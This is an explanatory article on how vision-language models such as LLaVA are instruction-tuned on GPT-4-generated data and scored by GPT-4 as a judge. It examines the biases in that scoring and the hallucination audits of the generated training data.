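# Training vision-language models on data from stronger models, and judging them with GPT-4

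## How vision-language models are trained to follow instructions, and how models came to grade them

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can show one a photograph and ask what is unusual about it, or show it a chart and ask which year had the highest sales. Developers commonly teach a VLM to handle such requests by training it on questions and answers that a stronger model wrote, then measure the result by having a strong model grade its answers. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 for both purposes when it introduced LLaVA, the VLM whose approach later developers followed.

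### The parts of a VLM

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) lists three parts that modern VLMs typically share: an image encoder, a language model, and a component that connects them. The encoder cuts the picture into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a vector, which is a list of numbers. At that size, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 vectors. Further processing mixes information between the squares, so the vector for a patch of fur can also encode that the fur belongs to a dog.

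The language model is the same kind of system that runs a text chatbot. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Since its vectors differ in format from the encoder's, a connector has to convert one into the other. LLaVA's connector was a single matrix. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a somewhat larger one, a two-layer neural network that also merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into one. After conversion, the image vectors enter the language model alongside the words of the user's question, and the model writes its answer token by token:

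p(answer | image, instruction) = p(x₁ | image, instruction) × p(x₂ | image, instruction, x₁) × p(x₃ | image, instruction, x₁, x₂) × …

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the tokens of the answer. The image appears in every factor, but the formula doesn't force the model to use it much. After the words "a man riding a", the language model can produce a likely next word without any picture. This is one way a VLM comes to hallucinate, that is, to make a statement about an image that the image does not support.

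Few developers train every part of a VLM from scratch. In *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling*, Bordes, Pang and colleagues (2024) estimate that the computing for CLIP, a widely used image encoder, would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at public cloud prices. The developers of MiniGPT-4, an early VLM, used an existing encoder and language model and trained only a linear connector between them. The main round of training took about ten hours on four processors. But a VLM built this way inherits the errors and biases of its parts, and models from different developers can share the same parts. Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B, for example, both use the Qwen2 language model (*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). A judge may therefore be related to the model it grades even if the two come from different companies.

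A few recent models drop the separate encoder and feed patches of pixels into the language model with little processing. Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, examined two of them, Gemma-4 12B and Inkling-Small, and found that the early layers learn to act as an encoder. The three-part description is therefore still a fair guide.

### From captions to instructions

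Training usually has two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to connect image vectors to words from a large number of images paired with captions, mostly from the web. Captions give the model little practice in answering a particular question, so the second stage is instruction tuning. Developers give the model triples of image, instruction and answer, and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the answer's tokens, as given by the formula above. Liu and colleagues called this visual instruction tuning.

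A model trained this way learns to reproduce the correct facts in its training answers, along with their length, tone and any mistakes. So it matters who writes those answers, and in early 2023 few people had written suitable ones.

Hundreds of millions of image captions were available, but far less instruction data for images. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the work being "time-consuming and less well-defined" when crowd workers do it. A worker asked to mark every dog in a picture knows when the job is done, but that is harder to judge when the job is to invent a worthwhile question and answer it at length. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) describes the same difficulty for text, because writers need creativity to think of new tasks and expertise to solve them, and most fall back on familiar ones. Detailed image annotation is also expensive, and Bordes and colleagues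 note that the resulting datasets tend to be small.

Researchers already had human-made datasets for visual question answering, but the answers in them are often only a word or two long. *SVIT* (2023) cites a finding by Gong and colleagues that simply turning such datasets into instruction data made a model worse. One would expect this if models copy the style of their training answers.

### Teachers and students

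Researchers working only with text had already found a way around the shortage. Wang and colleagues started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote. At each step they showed GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, eight tasks from a growing pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3 itself, and had it write more. A filter removed instructions that were too similar to existing ones, as well as those with words such as "image" or "picture", because a text model could not act on them. The process produced about 52,000 instructions. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that only 54% were valid in every part.

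Training on this rather poor data still raised GPT-3's score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. Some of the gain is explained by the low starting point, since untuned GPT-3 usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Flawed examples can probably teach a model what an answer looks like, even when their facts are unreliable.

GPT-3 was learning from its own output there. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used two models instead. OpenAI's more capable text-davinci-003 wrote 52,000 examples for less than $500, and the Stanford group spent less than $100 training LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on them. Training text written by a model is called synthetic data. The model that writes it, here text-davinci-003, is the teacher, and the model that learns from it, here Alpaca, is the student. Five of the researchers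 compared the two models' answers blind, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. Both models typically gave shorter answers than ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. But Alpaca seemed to make false statements often, even compared with text-davinci-003. This is thin evidence, but it suggests that a student can pick up its teacher's manner more easily than its knowledge.

Vicuna followed within weeks. LMSYS, a group of researchers from Berkeley and several other universities, trained LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to a sharing website. ChatGPT was in effect the teacher, although the conversations weren't produced for training. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300. LLaVA then used Vicuna as its language model and GPT-4 to generate its image instructions, so it learned from both ChatGPT and GPT-4.

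Developers have continued to train VLMs on data from stronger models. *Molmo and PixMo* (2024) observed that the strongest open-weight VLMs (those whose parameters anyone can download) relied heavily on synthetic data from proprietary ones. More than a year later, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made much the same point about video in *Molmo2*, adding that the developers who do not use such data do not disclose their data at all. Both Molmo projects set out to do without a proprietary VLM as teacher. For Molmo2, annotators described video clips aloud, which gives more detail than typing. Even so, when annotators wrote questions about videos, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the first answers from a written caption, and people then accepted or revised them.

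The amount of data has also grown. LLaVA's instruction set had 158,000 samples. *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) combined more than 200 public sources into a set of 24 million samples.

### Why scoring an answer is hard

Evaluating a student model that writes paragraphs requires a way to score them. The traditional automatic method is to count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. BLEU counts the short runs of words that appear in both. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order.

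Scoring an answer by how many words it shares with a reference answer can rank a wrong answer above a right one. If the reference is "The dog is asleep on the sofa", the wrong answer "The dog is awake on the sofa" matches six of the seven words, while the correct answer "A puppy naps on the couch" matches only two.

The damage may be tolerable for short factual answers, but not for open-ended ones. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (2016) plotted such scores against human ratings of chatbot replies, and the plots looked like random noise. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) found that ROUGE-L barely separated trivial baselines from strong answers, because a question like "What causes traffic?" has many good answers. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) found that, on one set of comparisons between models, picking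 the longer of two answers agreed with people more often than any metric not trained on human ratings.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem but miss much of what instruction tuning changes. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (June 2023) listed LLaMA-13B at 47.0 and Vicuna-13B at 52.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The same page rated them 826 and 1061 on the Elo scale used in chess, based on votes by people who compared their answers with those of other models. With a gap that wide, the higher-rated model should win about four contests in five. People's votes are the natural standard, but they are slow and expensive to collect.

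Researchers therefore use a judge, a model that scores answers or chooses between them. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) distinguish several ways of using one. In one, the judge sees a question and a single answer and gives a score, say out of 10. This needs fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift if the judge model changes. In another, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. These comparisons are more stable, but their number grows with the square of the number of models. The 28 models on the June leaderboard would need 378 pairings.

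Either method can include a reference answer as a key, which needs to be correct. On ten mathematics questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a key and in 3 of 20 with one. The judge can also treat the reference as a competitor and score it in the same way as the candidate. The developer then divides the candidate's total by the reference's total to get a relative score, so 100% means that the candidate scored as high as the reference, whatever the reference's quality.

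A judge grading answers about an image needs either the image or a written description of it. A text-only judge has only the description, so it cannot check anything the description leaves out. Developers now also use judges to rate training data. Wiedmann and colleagues had two Qwen models rate every exchange in FineVision from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Filtering the data strictly by those ratings produced worse models than keeping it varied, so a high rating does not guarantee that an exchange is useful for training.

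### Vicuna and the 90% claim

LMSYS's blog post *Vicuna* (March 30, 2023) made this kind of grading popular. The team chose eight categories of question, including roleplay, coding and rough numerical estimation. GPT-4 generated questions, the team selected ten per category, and five chatbots answered all 80. For each question, GPT-4 received Vicuna's answer and one other chatbot's in a single prompt, and gave each answer one score out of 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, for a maximum total of 800.

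| Compared with | Other model's total | Vicuna-13B's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Google's Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The claim in the post's title, "90%* ChatGPT Quality", comes from the last row. The asterisk leads to a note that calls the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". LMSYS also wrote that the method was not yet rigorous and that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics.

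These cautions were justified, and the table gives further reasons for them. Vicuna's total on the same 80 questions ranges from 638 to 704 depending on which model it was compared with, so the scores are partly relative. Vicuna's 92% of ChatGPT's total is also less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4 gave even a weak model a fairly high score. ChatGPT averaged about 8.7 out of 10 and Vicuna 8.0, but LLaMA-13B, which had no instruction tuning, still averaged 6.4. ChatGPT scored strictly higher than Vicuna on 55% of the questions.

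Three months later the same group published scores from a harder test, in which GPT-4 graded one model's answers at a time. Vicuna-13B scored 6.39, about 80% of the 7.94 scored by GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. LLaMA-13B fell to 2.61. The model versions may have differed between the tests, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. Still, a drop this large suggests that the original figure depended a good deal on the choice of questions and the grading method.

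LMSYS noted that others had by then begun using GPT-4 to grade models. Zheng and colleagues gave the practice firmer support by showing that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also documented biases in its judgments.

Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, compared with ChatGPT, and judged by another OpenAI model. For LLaVA, in April 2023, GPT-4 wrote the image instructions, wrote the reference answers and graded both sides. LLaVA's relative score was 85.1%. That score may reflect how well LLaVA answers questions about pictures, but it may also reflect how much its answers resemble GPT-4's, since its training rewarded that resemblance. This makes scores hard to interpret when one model, or one family of models, is teacher, reference and judge.

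## How LLaVA's training data and its 85.1% score were produced

The version of GPT-4 that Liu and colleagues used in early 2023 accepted only text, so they gave it a written description of each picture. GPT-4 worked from such descriptions when it wrote LLaVA's training data, and again when it wrote the test questions, answered them and graded the answers.

### Describing a photograph to a text-only model

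The photographs came from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Each photograph has about five captions, written by different people, and a list of bounding boxes, which are rectangles around individual objects. Each box is recorded as a label, such as "person", and the positions of its top left and bottom right corners, as fractions of the picture's width and height. The captions gave GPT-4 a description of what was going on, and the boxes gave it the number of objects and their locations.

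Liu and colleagues wrote a prompt for each type of data they wanted. Each prompt contained general instructions, a few worked examples, and then the description of a new photograph, and GPT-4 had to produce a similar example for that photograph. This is called in-context learning because the model learns the task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. The team designed the examples by hand, and they were the only human annotation in the process apart from COCO's own captions and boxes. A copy of the project's code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, contains eight worked examples based on six photographs.

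| Type of data | Samples | Description in the prompt | What GPT-4 wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 58,000 | Captions | Several questions and answers about objects, actions, numbers and positions |
| Detailed description | 23,000 | Captions and boxes | An account of the whole scene, paired with one of 16 stock requests |
| Complex reasoning | 77,000 | Captions and boxes | A question that needs background knowledge or inference, and a long answer |

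The samples cover about 80,000 photographs. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues also generated data with ChatGPT. They found GPT-4's data consistently better, for example in spatial reasoning, but they give no figures.

For LLaVA's conversations, GPT-4 had to ask only questions with definite answers. Some of these were meant to cover counts and relative positions, but the published conversation prompt contains no bounding boxes, so GPT-4 could answer those only when a caption supplied the fact. In one worked example, the answer that a skier is alone comes from a caption that mentions "a single person skiing".

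The instructions for the other two types forbade any mention of captions or boxes and ended with "Always answer as if you are directly looking at the image." As a result, the finished data doesn't distinguish what a COCO annotator recorded from what GPT-4 filled in. In a worked example of the reasoning type, about a fire hydrant in deep snow, the answer includes the claim that the city has to clear its roads and sidewalks constantly, but the captions mention only a hard winter and one recently plowed sidewalk.

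### The black SUV

Liu and colleagues illustrate the process with a photograph of people packing a car. Its five captions describe people and luggage around a black vehicle in an underground garage. Two call the vehicle an SUV and one calls it a van. Twelve bounding boxes mark three people, two backpacks, two suitcases, a bicycle and four cars, the largest of which is the SUV.

The conversation sample asks what type of vehicle this is, where it is parked and what the people are doing, and the answers rephrase the captions. The detailed description also draws on the boxes, listing the bags, the bicycle and the other cars. Boxes make it possible to count objects too. In another worked example, the answer states that a man is wearing ten ties, and the prompt lists ten boxes labeled "tie".

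The question in the reasoning sample is what challenges the people face. The answer starts with fitting in all the luggage, then adds that the bags must not make the passengers uncomfortable or block the driver's view. Neither the passengers' comfort nor the driver's view is in the captions or the boxes, but both are sensible things to write about almost any overloaded car.

The boxes also show how the description can go wrong. One backpack's box has corners at (0.755, 0.413) and (0.846, 0.692), and one suitcase's has corners at (0.758, 0.413) and (0.845, 0.690). Two boxes this similar probably mark a single bag that annotators labelled twice. Someone looking at the photograph could tell, but the description counts two backpacks and two suitcases. It also places one of the three other cars behind the SUV and slightly to the left, although all three cars' boxes begin at about the SUV's right-hand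 edge or further right.

However, the description and the reasoning answer both come from the published prompts, where they serve as worked examples for GPT-4 to imitate, so they are not ordinary GPT-4 output. They show what the researchers asked for, and the apparent slips were already in those examples. It would take an audit of the finished data to find out how often GPT-4 made similar mistakes across the 158,000 samples.

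### Training on the answers

For the first of LLaVA's two training stages, Liu and colleagues took 595,000 captioned pictures from CC3M, a collection drawn from the web. They chose these to cover a wide range of things, ignoring phrases that occurred fewer than three times and taking at most 100 captions for each common one. Each caption became the answer to a request such as "Describe the image concisely." The team trained only the connector's matrix and kept the image encoder and the language model fixed. In the second stage, they trained the connector and the language model together on the 158,000 samples from GPT-4. The first stage took about four hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors, and the second took about ten.

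Both stages used the objective described earlier, the probability of the training answer. In logarithms, the product of token probabilities becomes a sum:

log p(answer | image, instruction) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | image, instruction, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The training loss is summed over only the tokens of the answer and the marker that ends it, so LLaVA learned to generate answers rather than questions.

In the second stage, each xᵢ is a token that GPT-4 wrote. Suppose a training answer mentions "two suitcases" but the photograph shows one. If LLaVA gives "two" a probability of 0.25, that token adds log 0.25, or about −1.39, to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.5 increases this to about −0.69, so training pushes LLaVA towards "two". The objective doesn't compare the answer with the picture, so it rewards matching GPT-4's phrasing as much as matching its facts.

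### How GPT-4 graded LLaVA

The 85.1% comes from a test that Liu and colleagues later named LLaVA-Bench (COCO). It worked as follows:

1. The researchers picked 30 photographs at random from COCO's validation split, a part of the collection set aside for testing.
2. The pipeline that had produced the training data produced three questions per photograph, one of each type, for a total of 90.
3. LLaVA answered each question from the photograph.
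4. Text-only GPT-4 answered the same question from the captions and boxes. Its answer served as the reference answer.
5. Text-only GPT-4 then received the captions, the boxes, the question and both answers. It gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 10, using the same four criteria as in the Vicuna test, one of which was level of detail, and explained its verdict.

The code published on Hugging Face uses gpt-4-0314, a March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4, as the judge. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to a low 0.2. According to a comment in the code, the best value was still to be worked out. The code includes a later version of LLaVA, so it may not match the original run in every respect, but its steps fit the paper's description.

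For a second test set, the documentation gives the order in which the judge sees the answers, with the reference first and the candidate's second. The COCO set probably used the same order, because the script that computes the percentages divides the second score by the first, which would make sense only with the reference first. The mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues used both orders to guard against position bias, a change in verdict caused by the order of the answers. Using one order in all 90 comparisons would make LLaVA's percentage too low if GPT-4 tends to favour the first answer, and too high if it tends to favour the second.

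The code reads both scores from the first line of GPT-4's reply, and the explanation follows. Liu and colleagues wanted the explanations to help them understand the models better. But GPT-4 writes one token at a time, so an explanation that comes after the scores cannot have influenced them. It may still point to a real fault in an answer, but it is weak evidence of how GPT-4 arrived at the scores.

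### Turning the scores into a percentage

The script averages each side's scores over all the questions and divides one average by the other:

relative score = 100 × (candidate's average score) / (reference's average score)

The number of questions is the same on both sides, so dividing the totals gives the same result. Here is an example with three questions and invented scores:

| Question | Reference | Candidate | Candidate as a share of reference |
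|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 88.9% |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 75.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 9 | 90.0% |
| Total | 27 | 23 | 85.2% |

The relative score is 23/27, or 85.2%. Averaging the three percentages in the last column would give 84.6%, because it would count every question equally, while the ratio of totals gives more weight to questions on which the reference scored well. LLaVA's published results fit the ratio of totals. Its relative scores on the three types of question were 83.1, 75.3 and 96.5, which average 85.0, while its overall score was 85.1.

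A relative score of 85% means that the candidate's average score was 85% of the reference's, not that 85% of its answers were right. The same percentage can come from high or low scores. If GPT-4 had given the reference answers 8, 7 and 8, the same candidate scores would have produced 100%. A candidate can also get more than 100%. The lowest score GPT-4 can give is 1, so a model that gave only worthless answers would still get 11% against a reference that averages 9.

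The code also has a small flaw. When it cannot read two scores in the judge's reply, it records −1 for both answers, and the script that computes the percentage includes those values unless someone excludes the question by hand. Adding one such failure to the example above would change the result to 22/26, or 84.6%. With 90 questions, an occasional failure would matter much less.

Grading responses against a fixed reference answer remained normal practice. *LLaVA-Critic* (2025) lists it among the common ways to use GPT-4 to evaluate VLMs.

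### What LLaVA was compared with

A score of 85.1% means that the judge rated LLaVA's answers lower in total than GPT-4's. The GPT-4 in this test was given only text, not the photographs. A GPT-4 that could see them might have scored higher or lower, so the 85.1% does not establish how LLaVA compares with it. People sometimes take the score to mean that LLaVA was nearly as good as GPT-4 at understanding images, or better. For example, a comparison of the two models published by Encord, a company that sells tools for preparing training data, wrongly states that LLaVA "did better than GPT-4" with this score.

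Liu and colleagues also informally compared LLaVA with a GPT-4 that could see images, using examples that OpenAI had published. One picture shows a man ironing clothes on a vehicle in city traffic. GPT-4 explained in one sentence that he was using an ironing board attached to the roof of a moving taxi. LLaVA wrote a paragraph that placed him on the back of "a minivan or van" and discussed balance and safety. Both answers identify the joke. The researchers thought the two models' reasoning "quite similar" on the two examples they discuss, but two examples are too few to support a percentage.

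The text-only reference was useful because it indicates what the teacher could do if recognition were almost perfect. A VLM has to recognise what is in a picture and then write a useful answer. GPT-4 could skip the first task because people had already recorded the main facts. Liu and colleagues call this an "approximate theoretical upper bound", and a smaller student that has to find the facts for itself would probably fall short of it. The judge had the same facts, so it could catch some errors without seeing the picture. If LLaVA had reported six people around the SUV, the three boxes labelled "person" would have revealed the error.

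The bound is only as good as the description GPT-4 receives, which gives it an advantage over LLaVA only on details the annotators recorded. LLaVA might correctly report the colour of a suitcase or the words on a sign, but if the description omits that detail, GPT-4 can neither include it in its reference answer nor confirm it when grading. The description can also mislead. In the SUV photograph, the boxes appear to show four bags when there are three, so a judge that relied on the boxes would mark down a model that correctly reported three.

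Liu and colleagues presented the method as a starting point. In their appendix, they report that GPT-4's grading was "consistent and accurate in our study", but they leave its robustness in other situations to future work. They also say that the degree of hallucination and the understanding of fine visual detail still needed consideration.

### Which training data raised the score

The researchers used the same test to find out which parts of the data mattered by grading versions of LLaVA trained on different selections of it.

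| Instruction data | Conversation questions | Description questions | Reasoning questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 24.0 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| Conversations only | 76.5 | 59.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | 81.0 | 68.4 | 91.5 | 80.5 |
| Descriptions and reasoning only | 81.5 | 73.3 | 90.8 | 81.9 |
| Everything | 83.1 | 75.3 | 96.5 | 85.1 |

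These differences are easier to interpret than the 85.1%, because a fault in the questions or the judge that affected every version equally would not change the versions' ranking. The first step, from 21.5 to 73.8, is far too large for a quirk of grading to explain. Without instruction tuning, LLaVA had been trained only to write short captions, which are poor answers to most questions.

The later steps are more ambiguous. The version trained without conversation data scored 81.5 on conversation questions, while the version trained only on conversations scored 76.5. Liu and colleagues infer that reasoning ability and conversational ability complement each other. They may be right, but the better version also had 100,000 training samples rather than 58,000, and its samples had long, detailed answers. The judge scored answers partly on their level of detail, so LLaVA may have scored higher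 because it understood the pictures better or because it had learned to write more about them.

The third row gives some support to the second explanation. Adding 5% of the descriptions and 10% of the reasoning samples to the conversations, roughly 9,000 samples in total, raised the overall score by 6.7 points. So few samples probably couldn't teach a model much about recognising objects, but they could easily teach it what a thorough answer looks like. They might also have taught it to use knowledge its language model already had, which would be an improvement for the user. We can't tell from the scores alone which of these happened.

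LLaVA came closest to the reference on reasoning questions, at 96.5, and was furthest from it on descriptions, at 75.3. This may be because reasoning questions depend less on identifying what is in the picture accurately. Once a model has identified people, a car and a lot of luggage, it can answer a question about the challenges of packing mostly from general knowledge. A full description has to cover what is in the scene, and the reference had the advantage of a list of objects and their positions.

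### A harder set of pictures

The COCO test used the same kind of photographs and questions as the training data. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second set, LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), with 60 questions about 24 images, including indoor and outdoor scenes, memes, paintings and sketches. They wrote a highly detailed description of each image themselves and chose questions to suit it. The grading script for this set, also on Hugging Face, follows the same procedure but uses that description in place of COCO's captions and boxes.

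| Model | Relative score |
|---|---|
| LLaVA | 67.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 38.1 |
| OpenFlamingo | 19.1 |

LLaVA's score fell from 85.1 on the COCO set to 67.3 here, but GPT-4 also had better information for its reference answers, so the drop does not measure how much worse LLaVA did on unfamiliar images. For the COCO images, GPT-4 had five short captions and some bounding boxes, whereas here it had a careful description by someone who had studied the image. Better-informed reference answers probably score higher, which lowers LLaVA's percentage even if its own answers are just as good. The harder images and hand-picked questions will also have contributed, but the published scores do not show how much of the drop each factor caused.

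The other two models are earlier VLMs without comparable instruction tuning. LLaVA's lead over them is large, and the example answers suggest that much of it is real. One picture is a meme of chicken nuggets arranged as a world map, under a caption about the beauty of the Earth from space. When the researchers asked for an explanation, BLIP-2 more or less repeated the caption, and OpenFlamingo described a chicken nugget on the International Space Station. LLaVA explained that the nuggets stood for the continents, although it also invented a line of small text as the punchline. Most people would surely prefer LLaVA's answer, but it is less clear whether they would rate it higher by the same margin as GPT-4 did.

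A model's score can also depend on behaviour that has little to do with understanding pictures, such as refusing to answer. According to the project's July 2023 documentation, Google's Bard sometimes refused to discuss images of people, and scored 77.8 on this set but 84.6 without those images.

To check the judge, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the same set of LLaVA answers three times, and the results were consistent. This shows that little of the score comes from chance variation in what GPT-4 writes, but not that the grading is valid, meaning that the scores measure how well LLaVA answers questions about pictures. All three rounds used the same judge, instructions, descriptions and, if the researchers followed their documentation, the same order of answers. If LLaVA invents a red umbrella and the description doesn't mention umbrellas, GPT-4 lacks the evidence to catch the error in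 any round. Testing validity requires an outside standard, such as ratings by people who can see the images, or answers with known errors.

### GPT-4's four roles

On the COCO set, GPT-4 had four roles, and each could affect the score differently.

| Role | What GPT-4 did | Probable effect on LLaVA's score |
|---|---|---|
| Question writer | Wrote the 90 test questions using the training pipeline | Raises it relative to models trained on other data, because the questions resemble those LLaVA practised on |
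| Teacher | Wrote 158,000 training samples | Raises it by making LLaVA's answers better, and perhaps also by making them more like GPT-4's |
| Reference | Answered each question from the description | Sets the total that LLaVA's is divided by, so a weaker reference means a higher percentage |
| Judge | Scored both answers | Determines both totals, and can only check LLaVA's facts against the description |

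GPT-4's roles as question writer, teacher and judge also reinforce each other. As question writer, it had little basis for asking about anything missing from the captions and bounding boxes. The test therefore barely measures how well LLaVA handles small objects, text or subtle expressions, unless an annotator happened to mention them. The researchers also told GPT-4 as teacher to give detailed answers, with examples or reasoning steps to make them "more convincing and well-organized". They then told GPT-4 as judge to score answers partly on their level of detail, which LLaVA had been trained to provide.

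These connections could have raised or lowered the 85.1%. A judge may show self-preference, which means favoring its own output more than quality justifies. Here the judge's own output was the reference answer, so self-preference would have lowered LLaVA's percentage. There may also be preference leakage, in which a student scores too high because its judge is related to its teacher. That would have raised the percentage. The LLaVA results aren't enough to determine which effect was stronger.

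GPT-4 wrote the reference answers used to score LLaVA, BLIP-2 and OpenFlamingo, so any bias toward its own answers would lower all three models' scores. But only LLaVA was trained on GPT-4's answers, so only LLaVA could benefit from resembling them. Preference leakage is therefore a greater concern for LLaVA's lead over the other two models than for its gap from the reference, though the lead is probably too large for leakage to explain all of it.

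### The ScienceQA result

Liu and colleagues report another result, easily confused with the 85.1%, in which GPT-4 acts as what they call a judge. It comes from ScienceQA, a set of about 21,000 multiple-choice science questions, some with images. After separate training on ScienceQA, LLaVA answered 90.92% of the test questions correctly. Text-only GPT-4, which often replied that it lacked the necessary picture, answered 82.69% correctly.

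The researchers then combined the two models. When LLaVA and GPT-4 chose different options, the researchers showed GPT-4 the question again with both answers and asked it for a final choice. If the code could not find a clear choice in the reply, they kept LLaVA's answer. This raised accuracy to 92.53%, ahead of the previous best of 91.68%. On the test's 4,241 questions, that is about 68 more correct answers than LLaVA gave alone. A simpler combination, which used LLaVA's answer only when GPT-4 gave none, reached 90.97%, barely above LLaVA alone.

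Here GPT-4 helped choose the answers, and the code scored them against an answer key that came with the questions, so accuracy fell if GPT-4 picked a wrong option. LLaVA-Bench had no answer key, so any mistake GPT-4 made as judge became part of the result.

One published example is a question about whether a rocking chair is made of wood or silk. LLaVA, which had the image, chose silk. GPT-4, which did not, chose wood because rocking chairs are usually wooden. When asked to decide between the two answers, GPT-4 noted that it had no image, reasoned that silk was implausible, and chose wood again, but it attributed that answer to the assistant that had argued for silk. Wood is the correct answer, so the question counted as a success despite this mistake. The example shows how a model without access to the image can improve the score on an image question when general knowledge is enough to answer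 it.

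## What audits of the generated data find

General knowledge was enough to answer the question about the rocking chair. GPT-4 relied on it in the same way when it wrote LLaVA's training data from captions and bounding boxes, but there was no answer key to show when a photograph didn't fit the usual pattern. Several groups of researchers have since checked such data against the images, some by hand and some with other models.

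### How errors get into the data

When the captions and boxes left out details, GPT-4 added what is usually true of such scenes. *HalluciDoctor* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the description includes "a few traffic lights" that are not in the picture. The description also says people are gathering to fly kites, when they are sitting and watching.

A student trains on that description with the photograph as input. Nothing in the photograph helps to predict the words "traffic lights", but the student can still make them more probable by learning that they tend to appear in descriptions of streets. Training therefore rewards the student for relying on the surrounding words and the type of scene, so it may report traffic lights on other streets that have none.

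A true statement can also teach the student to guess if it includes a detail that the student's image encoder blurs, such as the name on a distant hotel sign.

### Counting invented objects

The usual measure is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced in two versions:

CHAIRᵢ = (objects mentioned but absent) / (objects mentioned)

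CHAIRₛ = (sentences that mention an absent object) / (all sentences)

One of their photographs shows a woman on the phone. A captioning model described her as "sitting on a bench", but there is no bench. The caption mentions three objects (woman, phone, bench), so its CHAIRᵢ is 1/3, or 33%. A second model wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone, which scores 0/2. For the two captions together, CHAIRᵢ is 1/5, or 20%, and CHAIRₛ is 1/2, or 50%.

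Rohrbach and colleagues combined COCO's object labels with its human captions to decide which objects were present. Using either source alone made the hallucination rates too high, because the labels cover only 80 types of object and people leave many things out of captions. CHAIR does not penalise wrong colours, wrong counts or omissions. Researchers still use it for current VLMs, for example in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026).

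The share of sentences that contain an invented object depends heavily on sentence length. If one mentioned object in ten is invented, independently of the others, a sentence with two objects contains an error 19% of the time and a sentence with six objects 47% of the time. The share of mentioned objects that are invented, CHAIRᵢ, also changes with the wording of the request. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports a CHAIRᵢ of 10.5% for LLaVA when the prompt asked for a "short caption" and 18.8% when it asked for a "brief description", which produced longer answers.

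### The audit of LLaVA's data

Yu and colleagues extended the sentence version of CHAIR to relations (who is doing what to what) and attributes (size, colour, state). They applied it to LLaVA's 158,000 samples, a repaired copy of those samples, and descriptions by MiniGPT-4 after training on each version. The table gives the share of sentences with at least one error of each type.

| | Objects | Relations | Attributes |
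|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's data, original | 28.1% | 36.0% | 33.7% |
| LLaVA's data, repaired | 8.3% | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 trained on the original data | 35.0% | 34.8% | 26.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 trained on the repaired data | 19.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 trained on the repaired data plus altered images | 16.6% | 17.1% | 20.3% |

Yu and colleagues report an overall hallucination rate of 32.6% in LLaVA's data, which is the average of the three figures in the first row. The share of sentences with any error must be at least 36.0%, and is probably higher because the three types of error need not occur in the same sentences.

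Models, not people, made these judgments. An object detector, GroundingDINO, labelled the objects, and an older vision model, BLIP, estimated whether each relation or attribute matched the picture. If the detector misses a small spoon, a correct mention of the spoon counts as an error. BLIP is the less reliable of the two. *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models separate correct sentences about images from incorrect ones, and BLIP averaged 52.6 on a scale where guessing gives 50. Those sentences came from newer VLMs with subtler errors, so BLIP may have done better on LLaVA's data. Still, the figure for objects deserves more trust than those for relations and attributes.

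In a manual check of 200 samples, the total accuracy score rose from 371 for the original data to 451 for the repaired data, while the quality score barely changed, from 412 to 405. The result supports the claim that the original data contains many errors and that the repair removes some of them, but it does not show what fraction of the samples contain errors.

To repair the generated data, a parser splits each answer into small claims, and ChatGPT turns each claim into a question. Three VLMs then answer the question from the image, and another model scores how well each VLM's answer agrees with the claim, from 0 to 1. If the average score is below 0.5, ChatGPT deletes the claim.

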